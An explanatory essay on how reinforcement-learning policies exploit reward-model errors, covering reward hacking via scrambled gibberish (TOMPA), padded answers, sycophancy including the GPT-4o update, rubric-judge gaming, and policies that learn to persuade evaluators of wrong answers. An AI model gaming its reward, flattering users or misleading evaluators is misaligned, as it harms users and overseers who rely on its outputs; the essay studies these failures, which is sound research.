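Zhang and colleagues tried two kinds of scrambling. The first was a random permutation of the vocabulary. The second paired a policy with a reward model whose tokenizer, the program that turns text into numbered tokens, uses a different numbering, so the same number stands for different text in each model.

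GRPO trained the policy on the scores alone, with no KL penalty. The policy wrote eight responses, each at most 2,048 tokens long, to each of 10,000 real user requests. For the evaluation, it wrote eight responses to each of 100 other prompts, and the team compared each response's score with the score of GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

The targets were two reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. One is built on Llama 3.1 8B and ranked first on the reward model benchmark RewardBench 2. The other is built on Qwen3 8B. The two models score on different scales, so scores are comparable only within a column.

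| Text scored | Llama-based: mean score | Llama-based: above GPT-5's answer | Qwen-based: mean score | Qwen-based: above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | +17.48 | – | +8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Trained policy, random permutation | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |
| Trained policy, mismatched tokenizers | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |

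Before training with the random permutation, the mean score from the Llama-based model was −18.15, and only 9 of 800 responses beat GPT-5's answer. The policy started well below random tokens and finished far above GPT-5, but its final responses were still gibberish after scrambling. One response to a prompt for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog repeated programming terms mixed with fragments of several languages. It scored +43.75, while GPT-5's story scored +30.63.

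Random tokens score low, so the reward model does not overrate all unfamiliar text. High-scoring gibberish is rare, but the policy still found it using only the scores. The mean score rose during training from a very low start, so the policy was able to follow increasing reward through gibberish.

The patterns the policy had learned worked less consistently across prompts against the Qwen-based model. With the random permutation, 57 of the 800 responses failed to beat GPT-5's answer. Of these, 48 came from six prompts on which all eight responses failed.

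Length also mattered. Zhang and colleagues cut off responses from the policy with the mismatched tokenizer at different points and scored them with the Llama-based model. The average score stayed below GPT-5's at every length up to 1,792 tokens, then jumped from about +7 to above +30 between 1,792 tokens and the full 2,048. Training never scored the shortened responses, so this jump is not evidence of a sudden improvement during training. The policy may have found patterns that work only near the maximum length. But the team did not report scores for the last 256 tokens alone, so the cause could also be something in the ending.

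The printed examples suggest that the policy's own writing, before scrambling, broke down as well. A permutation always replaces a token with the same substitute, so if a scrambled response keeps repeating a few strings, the unscrambled response must also repeat itself. The policy began as a model that writes ordinary answers, but training without a KL penalty moved it away from them because they scored badly after scrambling.

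TOMPA shows that policy gradients can reach off-manifold errors when scrambling removes the fluent starting point. Whether they would also reach them from fluent text is unknown, because Zhang and colleagues report no control run without scrambling. The same policy trained on unscrambled text might have ended up producing gibberish, readable text that the reward model overrates, or better answers.

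The scores give some reason to expect a different result from a policy that starts out fluent. Good answers score about +17 with the Llama-based model, while random tokens score about −3 and scrambled prose about −18. A policy that already writes good answers would probably lose reward if it began replacing them with nonsense, so it may have to pass through low-scoring text to reach the high-scoring gibberish. With scrambling, the policy started with low-scoring text and had no high reward to lose. But a fluent policy might be able to avoid the loss, for example by keeping a good answer and adding an odd ending, and the experiment does not test this.

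The paper also does not report KL divergence, so readers cannot work out how strong a penalty would have prevented the attack. The two reward models belong to the same series, so they may share weaknesses that others lack. Adv-RM, an earlier attack that also uses reinforcement learning, cannot supply the missing evidence because it searches only readable text.

### How far ordinary training moves

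Studies of ordinary training, in which nothing scrambles the text, generally find that policies stay close to the original model. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and software tool use. They compared reinforcement learning without a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate responses from another source. The model trained with reinforcement learning reached similar accuracy on the new tasks, kept more of its earlier abilities and had a smaller KL divergence from the original model.

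To find the cause, they trained the model on the science questions with four methods. Two used the model's own samples and two used fixed responses, and in each pair only one method also learned from wrong answers. Both methods that used the model's own samples moved the policy less than the other two for the same accuracy, so the sampling itself seems to keep the policy close to where it started.

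When a program marks each answer right or wrong, the always-right policy closest to the original model keeps that model's right answers in the same proportions. If the model starts out right 20% of the time, that policy is 1.6 nats away. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that policy gradients converge to the closest always-right policy under certain conditions on the policies the model can represent.

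The theorem offers little protection against a faulty reward model. It covers only rewards of 0 and 1, where a fluent right answer already gets the maximum reward. A reward model's scores have no such maximum, so a policy that already writes good answers can still raise its score by changing further. If gibberish gets the highest scores, the closest policy with the highest score writes gibberish.

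Their main measure of divergence could also miss gibberish. It averages over the original model's outputs instead of the trained policy's, so it mostly detects what the policy has stopped writing. A policy that wrote nonsense half the time and otherwise behaved like the original would score only 0.69 nats.

A more direct check is to measure how probable the trained policy's responses are under the original model. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. If every token has a probability of 50%, the perplexity is 2. On two competition problems, they compared 16 responses from a 7-billion-parameter model with 16 from a version trained by reinforcement learning. Under the original model, the trained version's responses had perplexities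 in the lower part of the range of the original's own responses.

Those responses were therefore more typical than average. For comparison, the string that Kwa and colleagues found has a perplexity of about 24,000 under Llama 2-chat. But two problems are a small sample, and low perplexity alone does not prove fluency, since repetitive loops also have low perplexity.

Yue and colleagues also counted the problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Trained models solved more with one attempt, but the original models solved more with tens or hundreds. In one set of runs without a KL penalty, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% with one attempt, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. Training had concentrated the policy on answers that the original model could already produce. Adding a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.001$ left single-attempt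 accuracy about the same but greatly reduced the share solved within 128 attempts, so this penalty did not preserve variety.

ProRL (2025), which trained models for unusually long periods, argued that reinforcement learning can take a model well beyond its starting abilities in areas where it was weak. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested ProRL's models question by question. Of 3,404 questions, the second ProRL model and its starting model both solved 2,388 at least once. The ProRL model alone solved another 48, and the starting model alone solved another 175.

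Much of the improvement came from making rare successes common. On a hard graph-colouring task, the first ProRL model was right 96% of the time with one attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model, but both solved every problem within 2,048 attempts. On three other tasks, the ProRL model did better than the starting model at every number of attempts Wu and colleagues tried.

Even the 48 gains may not require moving far from the starting model. Most were on non-mathematical tasks, where the team often drew only 1,024 or 2,048 responses per question. A model that fails all 2,048 times could still have a true success rate as high as about 1 in 700, at 95% confidence. Raising that rate to near certainty requires a divergence of only about 6.5 nats from the starting model.

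ProRL used a KL penalty, so it also doesn't test training without one. It periodically replaced the reference policy with a newer version of the policy being trained. Each replacement reset the measured divergence to zero, so the policy could keep moving away from the original model while the penalty stayed small.

In all these language model experiments, the reward depended mainly on whether an answer was right. An answer checker gives gibberish no reward unless it ends in the right answer, so the reward did little to push the policies away from ordinary text. The results support the claim that training does not move a policy far when reward is available nearby. They do not show what happens when a learned reward model gives higher scores to text further away.

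### When reasoning text became harder to read

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. A checker that looks only at the answer neither rewards nor penalises the wording of this reasoning, so the chain's readability shows whether a model stays fluent when the reward does not require it. Wu and colleagues found that the wording loosened somewhat in some models, where training made the choice of individual tokens more uncertain on average even as the final answers became more uniform.

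The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, without first showing it examples of good reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek then trained a successor, R1, on thousands of readable examples and added a reward for using one language consistently.

R1-Zero did have a KL penalty, but its reference policy changed during training. In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), DeepSeek explains that it periodically replaced the reference with the latest policy, because thousands of training steps can take a policy far from its start. DeepSeek also suggests that the model mixed languages because its base model had learned mostly from Chinese and English text. Switching between the two was therefore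 probably not very rare in the base model's output.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, found the path of rising reward that the sampling argument requires. They examined a small model at several points in its reinforcement learning. The model mixed languages more as training went on. Among responses to the same problem, those that mixed languages tended to be right more often. GRPO makes responses with above-average reward more probable, so it reinforced the mixing along with the right answers.

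Mixing languages seems to have helped the reasoning in some cases. When Li and colleagues made a larger model, QwQ-32B-Preview, answer Chinese versions of mathematics problems only in Chinese, its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points. Without this restriction, it switched languages on 77.4% of those problems. But the same restriction improved accuracy on questions from the Chinese college entrance examination. Training can spread a habit that raises the average reward even to problems where the habit lowers accuracy.

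Li and colleagues found that, with Chinese prompts, R1-Zero switched languages on 10.9% of problems and R1 on 27.1%, even though DeepSeek had trained R1 to mix languages less. They suggest that the difference may be due to how they generated text, which was to always take the most probable next token. A bilingual reader can follow most mixed text, so it departs much less from ordinary language than TOMPA's gibberish does.

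Stronger claims that reasoning turns into nonsense have partly failed to replicate. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reported that R1's reasoning on hard science questions was often unreadable. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated the experiment with the same code but a different hosting company. The mean illegibility score, judged by GPT-4o, fell from 4.3 to 2.3, and the share of responses that scored 7 or more fell from 20.3% to zero. R1 also gave fewer wrong answers. The original author accepted that a faulty hosting set-up had contaminated the results, so most of R1's apparent gibberish seems to have come from how the host ran the model and not from training.

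Some reasoning that looks like a new private language may be ordinary human shorthand. *The unintelligibility is ours*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, examines DeepSeek V3.2, whose training penalised long reasoning. Late in its reasoning, the model drops verbs and spaces and abbreviates names. If it had invented these abbreviations to save tokens, they should take fewer tokens than the full words, but "Dg" takes two tokens and "Dog" takes one. One abbreviated passage took 92 tokens, compared with 89 when written in full words.

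The model's occasional Chinese also contains a typing error that people make when they enter characters by their pronunciation. A language model does not type, so it probably learned the error from people's hurried notes. If so, reinforcement learning moved the model to a rougher kind of human writing, which is still on the data manifold.

The essay's explanation fits OpenAI's o3 less well. o3's reasoning contained phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", and commenters on the essay disagreed about the cause. One, who had studied o3's training, wrote that the repetition came almost entirely from later safety training, but that the meanings of words had already shifted during reinforcement learning. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) also reports that some terms in the model's reasoning changed meaning during reinforcement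 learning, before any safety training.

Another commenter quoted measurements of a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Characters from non-Latin scripts made up 0.55% of its reasoning tokens, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5, and often formed sensible substitutes for English words. Outsiders do not know what data or penalties were used to train these models, and a newer model may have picked up odd wording from an older model's reasoning. These cases are evidence that wording can drift when the reward does not depend on it, but they are not enough to separate the effect of sampling from the effects of the rest of the training.

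## Which reward model errors have fluent policies found?

Policies trained on learned rewards have mostly found reward model errors that involve ordinary prose. The policies write answers that are too long, agree too readily with the user, or argue persuasively for something false. In one early experiment the language broke down, but a reader could still work out the meaning. Whether a case counts as an on-manifold error depends on whether the reference policy could plausibly have written the output and whether the output's true quality is clear.

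### Summaries that turned into slang

Stiennon and colleagues trained policies with different KL penalties against an early version of their reward model, then asked labellers to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Under heavier optimisation, labellers liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. Researchers call it overoptimisation when the score used in training keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

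One of these policies had a divergence of about 250 nats. Its summary of a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics began: "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" The rest was a misspelled complaint and a crude demand for change. Its summaries of posts about a colleague who watched Netflix all day and about old scars had much the same complaint and the same demand. The policy had found a template that fit very different posts. Stiennon and colleagues note that the summaries still gave the rough gist.

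The reference policy would practically never have written these summaries. They were limited to 48 tokens, so a divergence of 250 nats is more than 5 nats per token. On average, each token was at least 180 times as likely under the trained policy as under the reference policy. Always producing the gibberish string that Kwa and colleagues found would take at most about twice as much divergence per token. The summaries are clearly bad, but they are off-manifold if we use probability as the usual proxy, even though they are made of recognisable internet slang.

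DeepSeek did not use a neural reward model for R1-Zero in 2025 because it had found that a policy may exploit one during large-scale reinforcement learning. Deliberate attacks on reward models, such as Adv-RM, also still find readable but low-quality responses.

The later reward models of Stiennon and colleagues were good at judging content. When the roles of the people in a summary were swapped, the largest model they tested this way scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. It was less reliable when labellers' improvements made a summary shorter, scoring the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

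### Longer answers

Length proved very easy for policies to exploit. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter models on three kinds of preference data: human judgements of answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack), and artificial preferences between chat replies (RLCD). Answers got longer in all three cases.

To find out how much of the higher reward came from length, they grouped responses by length into 20-token bands and compared rewards before and after training within each band. Any gain within a band must come from something other than length. They then repeated the training with a KL penalty three times as strong. The last column of the table shows how often simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models, preferred the policy with the stronger penalty to the one with the standard penalty.

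| Data | Tokens before training | Tokens, standard penalty | Tokens, tripled penalty | Reward gain not due to length, standard | Reward gain not due to length, tripled | Win rate, tripled against standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 120 | 2.0% | 15.1% | 45% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 250 | 53.4% | 56.5% | 45% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 97 | 27.2% | 19.1% | 43% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain came from writing longer answers. The stronger penalty prevented most of that lengthening but had almost no effect on length on RLCD and Stack, and it lowered the win rate on all three datasets. Length still accounted for most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD, so the penalty limited how far the policy moved without much changing what it learned. Stack is less informative because its answers were already close to the length limit before training.

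A short calculation suggests why a KL penalty is a weak defence against long answers. Suppose the reference policy has a chance $p = 1/100$ of stopping at each token, so that its answers average 100 tokens. A policy that lowers this chance to $q = 1/230$ and changes nothing else averages 230 tokens. Its divergence from the reference policy is

$$\ln\frac{q}{p} + \frac{1-q}{q}\,\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p} \approx 0.47 \text{ nats}.$$

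The standard penalty in these experiments is 0.04 points of reward per nat, so this divergence reduces the reward by 0.02 points, while the WebGPT policy gained 0.82. Real answers vary less in length than this assumption implies, and on WebGPT the lengths before and after training hardly overlapped, so the true divergence was larger. That may be why the stronger penalty had an effect there.

*ODIN* (2024) reports a broader search over training settings, again with a 7-billion-parameter model. A larger KL weight prevented excessive length, but it also kept the policy closer to the starting model and lowered its win score, which is based on wins minus losses against that model as judged by GPT-4. Once the reward was capped, the KL weight made little difference when answers were about as long as the starting model's.

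*ODIN* then proposes changing the reward model instead. The new model produces two scores, one trained to correlate with length and the other to be uncorrelated with it, and policy training uses only the second. At equal average lengths above about 210 tokens, the resulting policies had higher win scores than those trained on an ordinary reward model, and a small study with eight college students gave a similar result. One printed example is a request to prove that 3 + 5 = 9. The *ODIN* policy replied in 18 tokens that the sum is 8. A policy trained on the ordinary reward model, with an added penalty for length, used 69 tokens because it also repeated the point and offered further help.

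Padding of this kind is an on-manifold error. People write that way, as the reference policy sometimes does, and a reader can see that the extra sentences add nothing. Many other long answers are harder to classify because, as Singhal and colleagues point out, extra detail can be useful. They also found that rewarding length alone gave about the same win rates against the starting model (56%, 59% and 64%) as the learned rewards did (58%, 58% and 63%). Either the extra length improved the answers or the simulated annotators share the bias toward length. Without the KL penalty, the length reward did clearly worse on WebGPT and RLCD, even though the answers were longer. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty had kept the policy from lengthening its answers with repetition.

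### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy in language models means seeking a person's approval in unwanted ways, such as by endorsing a mistaken belief. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised and sometimes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. In another test, accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user tentatively suggested an incorrect answer. When users credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants also accepted the error, although they could name the right poet when asked.

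The team tested whether human preferences encourage this by having GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of responses for 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive, and fitting a statistical model to predict which response people chose. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, but its effect was modest. No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6%, and people also favoured truthful responses.

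Optimисing against the reward model used for Claude 2 increased some forms of sycophancy and decreased others. When Sharma and colleagues gave the same reward model a prompt in which the user explicitly asked for the truth, best-of-n sampling produced more truthful responses than with the ordinary prompt. The reward model could therefore distinguish truthful answers better than its scores under the ordinary prompt indicated.

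*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families, saved at different stages between the base model and the release. Dropping an answer when the user objects, a form of sycophancy, was largely absent from base models, which have learned only to predict text, but present in every model with further training. The reference policy in RLHF is usually a model that has already learned to imitate good responses, which is one of these later stages. If so, it already gives in some of the time, and a policy can do so more often with little KL divergence from it.

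The best-known case in a deployed product is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

Among other changes, the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment is that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It published no experiment that separates the effect of the new signal from that of the other changes.

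The usual checks missed the sycophancy, which OpenAI had no release test for. Automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the positive trial. Fluency may have helped hide the sycophancy, since each reply could pass for a warm answer from a helpful assistant.

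Sycophancy most clearly counts as an on-manifold error when there is a fact to check, as when an assistant gives up a correct answer. The value of praise or reassurance is less clear. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) point out that research on sycophancy doesn't test how people perceive the responses, and that sycophancy is hard to distinguish from related behaviours.

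### Writing to a checklist

Many developers now use rubrics to train models on open-ended tasks. A rubric is a list of criteria for a particular prompt, such as whether a medical answer mentions a certain side effect. A language model judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the training program adds up the weights of those that are met. The judge and the rubric together replace the reward model.

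Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge and once with a strong one. Every 25 training steps, they used three leading models from different companies to check the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. With the weak judge, the share of these criteria that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%.

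The judges misread responses in ordinary ways. They gave credit when a response met only part of a criterion, merely implied the required statement, or covered the right topic without making the right point. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each type hardly differed between the judges or over the course of training. The policy produced more and more of the ordinary near misses that judges tend to accept.

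A better judge does not correct for what the rubric leaves out. For the medical policy trained with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained policy to the original on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% was for accuracy or the absence of a fault. Responses grew much longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. This is a form of the familiar length problem, but false medical claims are a more serious fault than padding.

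These results depend on judgements by a panel of language models, although the panel agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with each other. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each configuration only once. But this kind of response is clearly on-manifold by the probability test, because any chat model might write a thorough, over-long medical answer. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) uses the term "linguistic reward hacking" for responses that satisfy a criterion's wording but not its intention.

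Mahmoud and colleagues had to infer which weaknesses the policy was exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted weaknesses by adding a bonus to the judge's score whenever a response had a chosen feature. The features were certain words, a certain format, phrases of blessing, and praise of the response itself. They tested each feature on an instruction-following dataset and a medical one, with a 4-billion-parameter policy.

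The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight settings. The exceptions were blessings in instruction following and the special format in medicine. Wang and colleagues suggest that these appeared too rarely in the policy's responses for training to find them in the time available, as the sampling argument predicts. In the other settings, the policy found the bonus anywhere from step 68 to step 478. It tended to do so sooner when responses with the rewarded feature also did well on the real task early in training. On instruction following, for example, the favoured words occurred slightly more often in successful responses, and their use began to climb rapidly at step 116. Self-praise occurred less often in successful responses, and its use didn't climb until step 478. Training that rewards good work also makes the harmless features that occur alongside it more common, and the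 policy can then exploit them.

Real quality sometimes fell sharply as a result. On a medical benchmark, the original model scored 42.8. Training without a planted bonus raised the score to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

Making rewards less predictable is a partial remedy. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly omits some of each rubric's criteria at every training step, so no single criterion is rewarded every time. This raised a stronger judge's scores on new questions by up to 3% on one benchmark and 7% on another. It narrowed the gap between the two judges but did not close it.

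### Convincing people of wrong answers

In most of these cases, a careful reader could tell that something was wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether training can also make errors harder for people to detect. In one task, a policy read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an argument and ten to judge a program, and earned more for correct judgements.

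The policy for reading questions was trained against one of two reward models. One was trained on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. In programming, a program earned the reward by passing the two easiest tests for its problem, with no learned reward model. This imitated how the evaluators checked programs in a pilot study. The table compares each policy before and after training, and its last column covers only problems that the policy got wrong both times.

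| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, evaluators approved more outputs, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators judged correctness worse than chance. This wasn't due to carelessness, since they used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions both before and after training, and after training they spent slightly longer on programs and wrote slightly more tests. When Wen and colleagues trained policies on true correctness instead, the answers improved and the remaining mistakes misled people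 far less often, so the fault lay in the reward rather than in reinforcement learning itself.

The trained policy defended wrong answers with invented statistics, selected quotations and consistent arguments. The untrained policy also invented evidence, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant, and it sometimes switched to defending the other answer partway through. The trained policy also wrote tangled programs that evaluators found hard to read and so judged mainly by running tests. One of these programs passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the untrained policy's attempt.

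These outputs are close to what the reference policy would write, since it already argued for wrong answers, though less well. How clear their quality is depends on the judge. Groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the correct answers to the reading questions, so anyone who took long enough could find them. The correct answers were not clear to the evaluators, and a developer who spot-checked a few responses could make the same mistakes.

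The definition of an on-manifold adversarial example is hard to apply here, because it requires a true label to compare with the reward model's score. If the label records whether an answer is correct, a persuasive wrong answer with a high score meets the definition. But a reward model learns to predict what people will approve, so if most people approve the answer, the high score is an accurate prediction. The score is then an exploitable error only when judged by correctness, which the reward model was not trained to predict.

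It is unclear how far this applies to the reward models in the experiment. The task-specific model learned from judgements that people made without a time limit, and Wen and colleagues did not report how often those judgements were wrong. The policy may have exploited the reward model's own mistakes and thereby learned habits that also misled hurried readers.

### Are these adversarial examples or biased labels?

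One could object that these errors have little to do with adversarial examples. People chose longer and more agreeable answers, the reward model learned to score such answers highly, and the policy learned to produce them. In the panda case, by contrast, no one had labelled anything like the altered picture a gibbon.

Stutz and colleagues concluded that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary generalisation errors, so they don't have to be strange inputs. A habit that raises the score on thousands of prompts can count as one if the reward model generalised incorrectly from its labels, but not if the labels themselves favour the habit. Training another reward model on the same labels and checking whether the error goes away can partly distinguish the two cases.

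Much of reward models' dependence on length goes beyond what the human labels require. On WebGPT, people chose the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, but the reward model's scores had a 0.72 correlation with length. This comparison is weak evidence on its own, because the correlation can be strong even when each extra sentence adds very little to the score. The better evidence is that accuracy barely changed when the correlation was reduced. When Singhal and colleagues added training pairs in which the worse response was a good answer to some other question, the correlation fell to 0.35, while accuracy on the human labels rose slightly, from 61.5% to 62.5%. *ODIN* removed almost all of the correlation, and accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%.

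Balancing the data was not enough to prevent it, either. After Singhal and colleagues evened out the length differences in the RLCD pairs, the correlation was still 0.62. They also found that a reward model had followed length in most of its confident mistakes. Length is easier to learn than other qualities, so a reward model trained on noisy labels relies on it. Some of the bias comes from people, though. Even the improved *ODIN* reward model was right on only 45.4% of pairs in which people had preferred the shorter response, compared with 39.3% for the ordinary one.

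The objection is stronger for sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found that the human choices themselves favored agreement, and users in OpenAI's trial apparently liked the flattering version of GPT-4o. The objection is stronger still if labelers are as easily persuaded as the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment, because a reward model that reproduced their labels perfectly would still reward false answers.

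More comparisons, or a better way of learning from them, should reduce a reward model's generalisation errors, but more labels from the same hurried raters would only make it reproduce their mistakes more exactly. A KL penalty cannot distinguish between these two kinds of error, because it depends on how often the reference policy writes something, not on why the reward model overrates it. In the silent-teacher experiment, too, the problem is in the labels rather than in what the reward model learns from them.

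## Are exploitable errors rarer among fluent outputs?

Padding, flattery and persuasive wrong answers are evidence that fluent exploitable errors exist, but not that they are common. "Rarer" could mean that few samples from the reference policy contain such errors, that ordinary reward maximisation rarely reaches them, or that even a search designed to find them fails. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a search can find outputs that a sample of any practical size would miss.

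### Errors in ordinary samples

Best-of-$n$ sampling is a convenient test of how often a reward model overrates ordinary text, because the reference policy wrote every candidate. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, express the true quality of the chosen response as an integral. With $u$ again standing for a response's rank, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest, let $g(u)$ be the average true reward of responses at that rank. The average true reward of the best of $n$ is then

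$$V(n) = \int_0^1 n\,u^{n-1}\, g(u)\, du .$$

As $n$ grows, the weight $nu^{n-1}$ shifts to the highest-scoring responses. The top 1% of responses carry 10% of the weight at $n = 10$ and 63% at $n = 100$. More sampling can hurt only if $g$ falls near the top, meaning the highest-scoring responses are worse than those just below them.

Gui and colleagues looked for such falls in real collections of responses, using several reference policies and learned reward models. They found few, all of them in code generation. This is good evidence that harmful errors are uncommon in ordinary samples, but it covers only tasks with checkable answers, not advice or essays, where padding and flattery are more likely to raise the reward.

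A reward model that usually ranks responses correctly can still give its highest scores to incorrect ones. Yano and Ishibashi (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-$n$ as a contest between the highest-scoring correct and incorrect responses. If both groups' scores are normally distributed, the incorrect responses can win despite a lower average score, provided that their scores vary enough.

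For example, suppose half of all responses are correct. Correct responses have an average score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while incorrect ones have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. About 64% of responses that score above 2 are correct, but only 15% of those that score above 4.5 are. Only about one in 1,300 responses scores that high, so someone who read a few dozen would probably conclude that the reward model worked well.

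### How far ordinary optimisation helps

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the founding measurement of overoptimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting human judgements throughout training would have cost too much, so they replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels. They then optimised against each proxy, by reinforcement learning or by best-of-$n$, and tracked both the proxy and gold rewards.

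The gold reward rose at first and later fell. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, these formulas fit the gold reward well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

The starting policy has a reward of 0, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the strength of a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, or about 6 nats, then confirmed its predictions up to $n = 60{,}000$, or about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

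The gold reward peaks where the slope is zero. For best-of-$n$, the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the peak is at

$$d = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}.$$

For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta \ln d - \beta$, which gives

$$d = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta} - 1\right).$$

According to the same formulas, best-of-$n$ loses its entire gain at four times the KL divergence at which that gain peaks. For reinforcement learning, the multiple is $e^2$, or about 7.4.

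Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, while $\alpha$ for reinforcement learning hardly depended on size. The divergence at which gold reward peaks is very sensitive to $\beta$, rising from about 55 nats to about 403 when $\alpha/\beta$ rises from 3 to 4. More training data also helped, but a larger policy did not make the proxy safer to optimise. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold reward at almost the same divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold reward.

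These curves support the hope that a policy finds real improvements before it finds harmful errors. They also confirm that harmful errors exist in ordinary text, since best-of-$n$ can choose only among responses the reference policy wrote. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to responses outside the range on which the proxy was trained. For best-of-$n$, these responses are extremes of the reference policy's normal output, not gibberish from a policy that has drifted.

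One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 responses, a proxy with 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and its gold score was 0.48. Out of 100 responses, and again out of 1,000, the proxy scored a sentence about a tornado "full of sharp debris" highest, at 0.90, but its gold score was −0.34. Out of 30,000, the response with the highest proxy score was a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge.

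The pothole also points to a weakness of the method. The gold model is another reward model, built on the same family of language models as the proxies, so the experiment counts any mistake they share as quality. The experiment also omits errors that human labelers would introduce, such as a preference for flattery.

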